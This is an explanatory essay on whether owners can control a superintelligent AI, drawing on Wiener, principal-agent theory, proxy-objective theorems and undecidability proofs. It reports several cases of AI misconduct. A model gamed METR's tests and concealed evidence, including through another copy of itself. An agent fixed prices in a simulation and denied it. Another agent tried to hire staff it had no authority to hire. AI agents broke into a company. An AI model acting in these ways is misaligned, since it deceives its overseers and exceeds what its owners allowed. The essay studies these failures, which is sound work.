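# Can the owners of superintelligent AI control its decisions, and what follows if they cannot?

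## What it would mean for owners to control an AI system's decisions

A superintelligent AI system would greatly exceed the best human performance in practically every field of thought. No such system exists, but several companies are trying to build one, and whoever succeeds will legally own it. Whether ownership would also give them control over its decisions is a separate question. According to an argument with roots in 1960, it would not, because a system more capable than its owner will make some serious mistakes that the owner cannot foresee, check or stop. On this argument, the links between automated systems will carry those mistakes into the economy and perhaps into society as a whole.

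Companies already face a milder form of this question when they let AI agents make decisions. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act over many steps, with little or no human approval of each one. For example, an agent can read an inbox, write and send a reply, and book a meeting, whereas a chatbot only drafts the email. The agent's owner is the company or person with the legal right to direct it and take the profits from it. The owner may be the developer, which trains the underlying model, or the deployer, which puts the model to use, often by renting access to it.

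Effective control is the practical ability to direct a system, notice when it goes wrong, and stop or correct it before it does serious harm. A legal right to give orders does not guarantee this ability. A column at NDTV Profit on AI in financial markets and elsewhere ends with the point that people may discover, once something has gone wrong, that they have the authority to intervene but cannot use it. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity considers much of the alarm about self-improving AI overdone, but still wants people in charge of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact".

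### Ownership, access and control

Suppose that a bank rents an AI agent to manage credit lines for small businesses. A laboratory trained the agent's model, keeps it on its own servers and charges the bank by use. The bank is the deployer, and it is the owner as far as lending goes, because it may tell the agent what to do and it keeps the interest. The laboratory is the developer and owns the model. Its engineers can alter or withdraw the model, which the bank cannot do, but they never see the bank's loans and could not tell a sensible lending decision from a foolish one. A contractor runs the software that passes the agent's orders to the bank's ledger, and its staff monitor those orders day and night and can hold them.

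One night the agent misreads a data feed and starts to cancel the credit lines of several thousand sound businesses. The bank's managers have the right to forbid this, but they are asleep. The laboratory's engineers could switch the model off, but they don't notice anything wrong. The contractor's night shift notices the surge in cancellations and holds the orders. The bank legally owns the lending and the laboratory has technical access to the model, but the contractor, which owns neither the loans nor the model, has effective control that night, insofar as anyone does. Without the night shift, nobody would have effective control, even though the bank's legal rights would be the same.

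Such an agent can cause harm without any failure of control. If the bank tells the agent to take advantage of customers who cannot easily switch banks, and it does, the owner intended the harm and control worked. Misalignment is a difference between what a system pursues and what its owner wants. For example, an agent told to keep defaults low might turn away nearly every new business, which lowers defaults but is not what the bank wanted. The cancelled credit lines were an honest error, because the agent was pursuing what the bank wanted but got a fact wrong.

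The remedies differ too. Tighter control by the owner doesn't prevent harm the owner intends, and may make it easier to inflict. Better-chosen goals would fix the refusal of new businesses but not the misread data feed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from earlier in 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sorts the dangers of very capable AI under five headings: the system's own aims, misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption, and indirect effects. He gives no separate heading to mistakes by a well-meaning system. This is a gap, because even a perfectly obedient system with no strange motives could make them.

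### The argument in four premises

The case that owners could not control a superintelligence, and that wide harm would follow, rests on four premises:

1. Instructions miss part of what owners want.
2. Owners cannot reliably check the decisions that result.
3. Owners cannot always stop or reverse those decisions in time.
4. Links between systems enlarge the errors that get through.

None of these requires that most decisions go wrong. Let an agent make 100,000 decisions a day, with 1% of them bad, whether from a gap in its instructions or from honest error. If checks miss a tenth of the bad ones, and the owner fails to stop a tenth of those in time, the number that do harm each day is

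100,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10.

How far each of the ten mistakes spreads then depends on the links between systems. Suppose the bank replaced the agent with a much more capable one that made a tenth as many mistakes, but nobody there could follow its reasoning, so the checks missed every mistake. The calculation would become 100,000 × 0.001 × 1 × 0.1, which is ten again. These figures are made up, but they show where the argument is most open to dispute. Greater capability should reduce the number of mistakes but may also make the remaining ones harder to catch, and nobody can yet measure which effect would be larger in a superintelligence.

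Each premise can be false while the others are true. A capable system might understand what its owner meant and ask when in doubt. Amodei expects AI to ask for clarification, as a smart employee would. That would reduce the gap in the instructions, though honest mistakes would remain. Checking may also be easier than it sounds. A bank can audit a loan, and software can verify a long proof that no person could have found, even though mathematicians have proved that no general method can predict what every possible program will do.

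Owners also sometimes have time to prevent or reverse a harmful decision. The bank could delay cancellations by a day, or reinstate the credit lines the next morning. If every harmful decision were that slow or that easy to undo, the argument would fail at this step, however poor the instructions and checks were. Links between systems affect how far the harm spreads. If other banks use different models and data, the harm is limited to one bank and its customers. It could ruin some of them, but it would not threaten an economy.

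### Wiener, Samuel and the origins of the argument

Most of this reasoning is more than sixty years old. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He cited a checkers program that adjusted its own strategy based on the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer with tactics the programmer had not foreseen.

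Wiener's main point was about speed. He granted that people might, in principle, come to understand anything a machine does, but perhaps only long after the machine had finished, so that their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared the user to a driver who learns of the wall by hitting it. Wiener thought that the human brain would remain superior at some level of reasoning for a long time, but that slow human reactions alone could nullify what he called "effective control", even if the machine was no cleverer than its owner.

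Wiener also saw that control requires information about what the machine is doing as well as a working off switch. A patient with locomotor ataxia, a nerve disorder, may have sound muscles and still fall over because no signal tells him what position his limbs are in, and an owner can lack information in the same way. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Six months is ample time to check the stock, so the example fits his thesis about speed rather badly. It better supports his point about missing signals, and another he drew from it and from tales of literal-minded magic, that anyone who starts a process too fast to interrupt should be sure the machine's purpose is the one they really want. Wiener's paper therefore already contains three of the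 four premises. It lacks the fourth, that links between systems enlarge errors; its examples concern a machine and the people who use it.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, published a refutation in the same journal, *Science*, that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). Any intentions it seems to show, he argued, are the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. This is a good answer to anyone who fears a machine with desires of its own, but a weaker one to Wiener, whose bottle factory has no desires and ruins its owner by following the rules. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" are the problem, because a programmer can specify a rule without foreseeing all that follows from it.

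Samuel's account also fits present systems less well than it fitted his own. Developers train a modern AI model on vast amounts of data and then find out how it behaves, rather than writing the rules it uses to reach its answers. Amodei says this is more like "growing" something than building it.

Two decades later Samuel had not changed his mind. Samuel (1981), *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, comments on an earlier and more hopeful paper by Wiener. In it, Samuel called Wiener's later worries an "almost paranoid obsession" and judged them largely unjustified, given how much good computers had done. That was a fair judgment on the record up to 1981. But Samuel also faulted Wiener for supposing in 1952 that certain tasks were impossible for computers when they were merely difficult. Information processing, one of the fields Wiener had ruled out, became their main use. Anyone who argues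 against Wiener's worries by citing what machines cannot do has to account for that mistake.

Two later writers considered machines more capable than those Wiener had discussed. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a superintelligent system could have almost any final goal, and that most goals would give it reason to gather resources and resist shutdown.

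### How capable the systems are in late 2026

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, produces the best-known measure of what agents can do. Its researchers give models tasks that people have also completed, then estimate the length of task, in human working time, that a model can finish at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. On 20 November 2026, METR released an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

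Models do much worse on tasks that can't be graded automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Figures from ordinary work are lower again. OpenAI reported in November that its agents complete, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The Russian technology site iXBT reports these figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), along with OpenAI's caution that staff may have changed the mix of tasks they hand over. At a 50% success rate, these agents fall just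 short of half a day on real research, compared with a week on METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks favour well-defined tasks and overstate what agents can do in messy ones. The two measures cover different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but Naam seems right about the direction of the bias.

Another of OpenAI's figures may matter more for control. Its agents now work 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, up from 0.5, and by mid-October more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once. Nobody can follow nearly six days of work step by step in one day, so supervision has to rely on samples, summaries or other software well before any system is superintelligent.

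### Whether superintelligence is coming at all

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives in a race to self-improving superintelligence. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. The next day Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, quoted the exchange in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport, 2026) and treated it as an admission that would be intolerable from any other industry.

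A day later, Newport denied the premise in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence or whether one is possible, and that larger language models, the kind of AI behind current chatbots and agents, will not be enough. The laboratories answer that AI will work out the missing steps by improving itself. Newport regards this answer as a rhetorical crutch, dating from the 1960s, that lets people avoid the technical details.

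Amodei had already set out the opposing case. He and his co-founders were among the first to document that AI systems improve predictably with more computing power and training. He says this trend is not certain to continue, but that if it does, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. He adds that AI now writes much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up work on the next AI systems.

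The first outside evidence on that last claim came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was based on an eleven-week investigation. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to figures quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The 1.9 estimate is fragile. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included, and that Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence.

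Commentators disagree about what these numbers imply. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects the worst, writes that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, though *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* also allows that the estimates may be wrong or that bottlenecks may appear. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, written in September before METR's assessment, calculated that the feedback from AI into AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, because each improvement in AI produces a smaller gain in the speed of research. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* cites a similar finding by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last.

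METR's assessment weakens one part of Newport's case. Outsiders have now tried to measure self-improvement with human help, so it is no longer just a figure of speech. The assessment does not refute his central claim, because faster progress on well-specified tasks is not evidence that the same methods will produce good judgement, and the models showed weak judgement in METR's own tests. Nobody knows whether further work with the same methods will close that gap, and forecasts in either direction go well beyond the data.

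Even if Newport is right to expect "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from the laboratories' present course, owners still have a control problem. His example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Wiener's argument applies to any machine that acts faster than its user can judge, and such machines have existed for decades. Superintelligence would mainly make decisions harder to check. The owner of a fast but limited agent can usually work out afterwards what went wrong, but the owner of a superintelligence might not be able to tell a brilliant decision from a disastrous one, even with unlimited time.

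## How an owner's instruction becomes a decision nobody wanted

The lending agent is following its instruction to keep defaults low when it turns away nearly every new business. The bank didn't say that it also wanted to make loans, because a human loan officer would have known. The argument's first premise is that every instruction to an AI system leaves out something like this. Economists and lawyers studied the same problem among people for decades before anyone applied their work to AI.

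### Contracts with gaps

Economists call this difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a bank, delegates work to an agent, such as a loan officer. "Agent" here has its older sense of anyone who acts for somebody else. The agent's interests differ from the principal's, and the principal sees only part of what the agent does. The ideal remedy would be a complete contingent contract, which sets the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation.

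*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why nobody can write a complete contract. People cannot foresee every situation, careful drafting is expensive, and there is little point in adding a term that a court could not verify. Its example is a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract looks complete, but neither side meant the seller to deliver after a hurricane had wiped out the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

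In AI, the counterpart of the contract is the reward function, a rule that scores what a system does during training. It has gaps for much the same reasons contracts do. Designers overlook some situations, decide that others aren't worth the effort, and often can't turn what they want into something a machine can learn from. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to race. The system instead scored highly by circling the same targets and never finished the course. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Their argument is a close analogy with contracts, not a proof.

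The comparison with a loan officer fails in one respect, because the officer comes to the job with his own interests, whereas an AI system has only the aims that its developer's training gave it. In principle, these could be the owner's aims. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that this helps only if the training got the aims right. If those aims differ from what people want, the system and its owner have conflicting interests, as an agent and a principal can, and each can do better at the other's expense.

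### How well current models fill the gaps

Contracts between people work in spite of their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. An employee told to cut costs doesn't sell the fire extinguishers. To find out whether an AI model would fill such gaps sensibly, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put one in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the first trial, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month. Its instruction, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, was to make a profit by stocking popular products, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes far below cost.

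The second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, used newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records and browse the web. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was simply making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which brought in no revenue. It also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

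The remaining gaps concerned law and authority. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price agreed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. When someone reported thefts, the shop agent tried to hire that person as a security guard for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. The agent also had no authority to hire anyone.

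Many human shopkeepers have never heard of the onion law, so that failure proves little. The attempted hiring is more telling, because almost any employee knows not to hire staff without permission. In both cases the agents backed down once a person raised the problem, but they hadn't thought to apply the rule themselves.

Anthropic's staff were trying to trick the agent, and so were the journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* who tested it next. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that the journalists got it to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. Such tests overstate how often an agent would fail with honest customers, but they are a better guide to how often it would fail at a bank, where some customers have a great deal to gain by misleading it.

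An owner's preferences are harder to determine than the law, because an agent can't look them up. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and an agent then traded a book on their behalf. Each person also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic considered this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It attributed the market's shortcomings mostly to what the agents did not know about people, rather than to how they traded. A more capable agent would have faced much the same limit after a five-minute conversation, unless it asked better questions.

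Owners may also fail to notice that an agent is serving them badly, which leaves them no reason to improve their instructions. In an earlier trial, 69 Anthropic employees let agents buy and sell their belongings, and the agents struck 186 deals. The company ran parallel versions of the market with different models. People whose agents used the weaker model got worse deals but did not seem to notice, according to Mint's *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace where AI agents bought and sold*.

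### What happens to whatever the score leaves out

Since owners can't write down everything they want, they usually pick a proxy objective, a measurable goal that covers only part of what they want. Examples are the bank's default rate and the clicks by which a social media company ranks posts. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people make it a target. The results can be very bad, according to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, because a system will often push the variables its objective leaves out to extreme values if doing so improves its score even a little, since the score doesn't count any harm this causes.

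Suppose a lending agent divides ten units of effort between screening out bad loans (*a*) and finding good borrowers (*b*). Both tasks have diminishing returns, and the agent's work is worth √*a* + √*b* to the bank. But the bank scores the agent only on *a*.

| *a* (the score) | *b* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

As the agent raises *a* from 1 to 5, both the score and the true value to the bank rise. Raising *a* from 5 to 10 doubles the score but cuts the true value from 4.47 to 3.16, and most of that loss comes in the last step, from 9 to 10. An agent that pursued the score only partway would do little damage and might even leave the bank better off, while one that maximized it would do the most damage.

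*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result. It assumes that the owner cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so nobody can increase every attribute indefinitely. The system has a fixed objective that includes only some of the attributes, and it keeps improving its score until it reaches or approaches the maximum.

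The paper's first theorem is that if the system settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the system could give up a little of a missing attribute to gain more of one that the objective includes, so it would not yet have reached its best score. This happens to *b* in the table.

By the second theorem, optimising any such proxy will eventually take the owner below any given level of value, however low, provided that an attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. This holds if and only if, for every level of value, the states that are both feasible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

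The table doesn't show such unlimited loss, because *b* stops at zero. Suppose instead that *b* can go negative, as a company's net cash can when it borrows. Each unit of *a* or *b* above zero adds 1 to the value, each unit below zero subtracts 2, and *a* and *b* still total 10. At *a* = 10 and *b* = 0, the value is 10. At *a* = 20 and *b* = −10 it is 20 − 20 = 0, and at *a* = 110 and *b* = −100 it is 110 − 200 = −90. The value can keep falling without limit while the score rises.

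These theorems are proved, but their assumptions may not describe a real system. Many agents stop when they finish a task, and owners do change their instructions. The theorems also don't specify how long the damage takes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid it. One is for the system to leave every unmentioned attribute exactly as it found it, so that any gain in the score is a real gain. This is hard to arrange because the owner may not know all of those attributes.

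The other solution is for the owner to keep revising the objective so that it always covers what matters most at the time. A proof shows that this reliably helps if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. The system must also let the owner make the revisions. If the system might be wasteful, the owner can guarantee against a loss only by switching it off immediately. The condition on speed corresponds to Wiener's worry, because an agent that acts faster than its owner can respond does not meet it.

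### Two models that pursued the score

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how poorly a score can reflect what it is meant to measure. The test had over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. As usual, METR estimated the length of task that the model could complete 50% of the time. In its June report, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

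The result therefore depended on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do. It also says that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. Still, an owner who looked only at whether the model passed would have believed it could complete tasks more than twenty times as long as METR's usual rule would support.

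A commercial example comes from Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending-machine business. Claude Opus 4.6, a later model than those in the shop, turned $500 into just over $8,000 on average across five runs, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. When it competed with other agents, it fixed prices with them. It also steered them towards expensive suppliers and later denied it.

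The shop agents failed in the opposite way. They were told to make a profit but gave money away. Anthropic suspects that their training to be helpful made them behave like a friend who wants to be nice. This is misalignment too, but not the kind in the theorems, because these agents didn't pursue their score hard enough. Opus 4.6 pursued its score hard and sacrificed honesty and fair competition, which most owners would have taken for granted. The comparison can't establish a trend, because one trial was real and the other simulated, and the models and instructions also differed. It does suggest that an owner shouldn't assume a stronger agent will be harmless because a weaker one was.

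### Erratic errors and systematic ones

An agent that pursues the wrong goal makes the same kind of mistake every time. Many AI errors are less consistent than that, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, set out to measure which kind dominates as models become more capable. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose an agent values the same house four times. If every valuation is $30,000 too high, the error is all bias. If two are $30,000 too high and two are $30,000 too low, the average is correct and the error is all variance. The mean squared error is the same in both cases. Hägele and colleagues use the term "error-incoherence" for the share of error that comes from variance, which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

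Hägele and colleagues asked models each question many times, usually at least 30, and compared the answers. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and safety, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more erratic their errors became. Long attempts were more erratic than short ones even on the same question, so the pattern was not just due to hard questions taking longer.

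Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, but their remaining errors became more systematic on easy questions and, less clearly, more erratic on the hardest ones. In a separate experiment, small purpose-built models learned to imitate a procedure for minimising a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

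Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, owners have a partial remedy, because averaging many answers to the same question reduces variance. In their test with o4-mini, averaging *E* answers cut the variance to roughly 1/*E* of its original size but didn't change the bias. A bank could have an agent assess each loan ten times and average the results. It can't do the same when the agent cancels a credit line, because the first cancellation already takes away the customer's credit.

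Hägele and colleagues also point out a large exception to the prediction. They chose tasks with clear right answers, where they believed the training objective matched what people wanted. Where it doesn't match, they worry that a more capable model will lose its other errors and keep the one that comes from the bad objective. On this point, the study therefore supports Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. It tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and nobody knows whether the pattern extends to a superintelligence.

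### Whether a superintelligence would know what its owner meant

One objection is that these are the mistakes of limited systems, and as far as knowledge is concerned, this is probably right. A superintelligence would understand people at least as well as people do, and would hardly need to be told that a bank wants to make loans. Much of what went wrong in the shop and the book market came from missing information or a failure to think of a relevant rule, and a better system should do better at both.

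A system can know what somebody wants without acting on it, just as a con artist can understand his victim. METR observed a hint of this gap in GPT-5.6 Sol, which both cheated and concealed misbehaviour. In some incidents that OpenAI reported to METR, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. A system has little reason to hide an act unless it has some understanding that people would object. But the model may have picked up concealment as a habit without that understanding, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

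Understanding what its owner wants leads a system to behave well only if training has given it the aim of doing what the owner wants. But developers can only reward behaviour that they, or their software, can observe and judge. Usually the behaviour that earns approval is also what the owner wants. Where the two differ, a system that understands both will earn more reward by seeking approval, and training will strengthen that tendency. Greater understanding then makes matters worse, because the system knows exactly where the two differ. If training does instil the right aim, greater understanding makes the system safer. The objection therefore depends on which aim training produces, which intelligence alone does not determine.

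Good behaviour during testing can also be misleading. METR was reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were visible enough for OpenAI to catch and report. It would worry more about future models that showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks outsiders cannot rule this out by testing a model before release, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

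A system that remained unsure what its owner wanted would have a reason to ask and to accept correction. The off-switch game, a mathematical model of when a machine would let people turn it off, is based on this idea. Amodei would then have good reason to expect AI to ask for clarification. But asking helps only if the owner has an answer. A bank may never have considered whether to keep lending in a town whose only factory is about to close, and its directors might disagree if asked. Even a superintelligent agent can't discover an intention that doesn't exist, so it would have to make a choice that its owner might later reject.

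### Gans's case for self-restraint

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the economist Joshua Gans argues that a superintelligence would have a principal-agent problem of its own. He starts from Bostrom's thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips takes over all the world's resources to make them. In his model, the strong can take whatever the weak have, and the paperclip AI begins with no power. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power.

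Under these assumptions, the paperclip AI will never create the specialist it needs, because a superintelligence would foresee the result. The specialist would want power, not paperclips, and would soon be stronger than its creator. It would take its creator's resources, and paperclip production would fall to zero. The paperclip AI could safely create AIs that did research, since these would have no power to seize anything and would refuse to create power-seekers for the same reason the paperclip AI does. Without the specialist, the paperclip AI would have to get its resources by voluntary trade, which Gans says could not leave people worse off.

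The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the first assumption is doubtful. An AI that could improve itself directly while keeping its original goal would face no rival. Gans admits that the danger would then return and that his paper can't say whether such an AI is possible. An AI that made copies of itself with the same goal might not face a control problem either, because Gans defines one as requiring the creator and the new AI to have different interests. Identical models can still come into conflict if they have different tasks. In Anthropic's shop, however, the chief executive ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and was meant to discipline it, but often indulged the same weaknesses.

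The argument also requires too much certainty. A plain-language version, Digitopoly's *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, claims that the paperclip AI would have to be "100 percent certain" of keeping control. That would be true only of an extremely cautious AI. Suppose the paperclip AI can make 1,000 paperclips alone, a million with a loyal specialist and none with a disloyal one. If *p* is the chance of loyalty, creating the specialist gives an average of *p* × 1,000,000 paperclips, which exceeds 1,000 whenever *p* is above 0.1%. Gans's proof in effect sets *p* to zero. He argues that a specialist could never be sure its work was finished, and so would keep gathering power. That is a reason to think *p* is low, but even with a very low *p*, creating the specialist can be worth the risk if a loyal one would make enough paperclips.

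Gans also assumes that someone will switch on a dangerous AI despite the control problem. He expects a superintelligence to be more prudent because it would understand the consequences. Yet people who understand a risk often take it when they fear that a rival will act first, and a superintelligence with rivals might do the same.

In a separate essay, *Of Homo Economicus and Superintelligence*, Gans treats rivalry as a source of safety, because superintelligences with different goals would limit one another. The economic theory he relies on predicts a Pareto optimal outcome, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. An outcome in which people own nothing can meet that standard. Gans notes that such an equilibrium did not help horses, which could not own property, and concedes that the theory alone gives no real assurance.

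Both of Gans's arguments are about machines that take power from people. A lending agent can turn away sound businesses using only the power the bank has already given it, and without creating another AI.

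## Whether a decision can be checked before it takes effect

An owner who cannot write perfect instructions might still catch the mistakes by checking each decision before it takes effect. The bank could read every refusal and cancellation its lending agent proposes and approve only those it agrees with. The argument's second premise is that owners can't do this reliably. A mathematical proof exists for one version of this premise, but it covers less than its title suggests. A more practical version is based on the limit to how much people can read and understand in a working day.

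### A proof about programs that harm people

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) proves that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether running it will harm people. The proof starts from the halting problem, which is to work out from a program and its input whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program and waiting doesn't settle the question, because a program that hasn't stopped after a year might stop the next day.

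In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no single method can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a method existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the method to its own code and then does the opposite, stopping if the method predicts it will run forever and running forever if the method predicts it will stop. The method would be wrong either way, so it can't exist. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable when no single method can answer every case correctly.

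Alfonseca and colleagues then construct a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program *T* and any input *I*, and does two things in order:

1. Run *T* on *I*.
2. Run HarmHumans, a procedure that harms people and takes a finite time.

*T* runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anyone by itself. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when *T* stops, because otherwise it never reaches the second step. Now suppose someone has a perfect harm checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), which answers yes if program *R* will harm people when it runs on data *D*, and no if it won't. Given HaltHarm as the program and the pair (*T*, *I*) as the data, it would behave like this:

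Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) = yes if and only if *T* halts on *I*.

The checker would solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*. Since nothing can do that, there is no perfect harm checker.

A lending agent could contain a routine that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and cancels every credit line at the bank if it finds one. To know for certain whether the routine is harmless, a checker would have to determine whether such a number exists, which mathematicians have been trying to do since 1742.

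Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result from harm to almost anything a program might do. If some programs have a particular property of behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. For example, no general method can tell whether a program accepts exactly one password. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it is under 1,000 lines long, which anyone can check. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that displaying superintelligence is also a property of behaviour, so people might not be able to tell when a superintelligence had arrived.

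### What the proof leaves open

The theorem covers all possible programs, but an owner has to check only one, and a method that fails on some programs may still work on that one. "Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" gives an example of how hard even tiny programs can be to analyze. A "busy beaver" is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no general procedure can identify one. In 2016 the record holder among five-state machines, which are very small programs, was one that ran for 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had been able to prove that about 40 rivals never stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of those cases and confirmed the record with a computer-checked proof, although the general problem remains undecidable.

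The theorem also applies only to checkers that are always right. Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as requiring a control strategy to stop the system whenever it would do harm and let it run otherwise. An overcautious checker, which blocks whatever it can't confirm is safe, meets only the first half of that definition. It would never let a harmful program through, but it would block the prime-number routine and many harmless programs, so the bank might lose some business. The proof doesn't rule out such a checker, or one that makes a mistake once in a million cases.

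Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. For safety-critical tasks such as train scheduling, engineers already use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. But it works only for very restricted programs and inputs, and Alfonseca and colleagues think a superintelligence restricted in this way would be no use against epidemics or poverty. That judgement about engineering may be right, but it isn't part of the theorem. They also accept that people run billions of ordinary programs without formal guarantees or harm. They say computability theory can't be used to determine whether the same "practical safety" would extend to a superintelligence.

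An owner's problem also differs from Turing's because the program has already produced an output that the owner can check. When the lending agent proposes to cancel a credit line, the bank has to judge whether the cancellation would be a mistake, not whether the program will halt. That judgment can be very hard, but for reasons that have little to do with undecidability.

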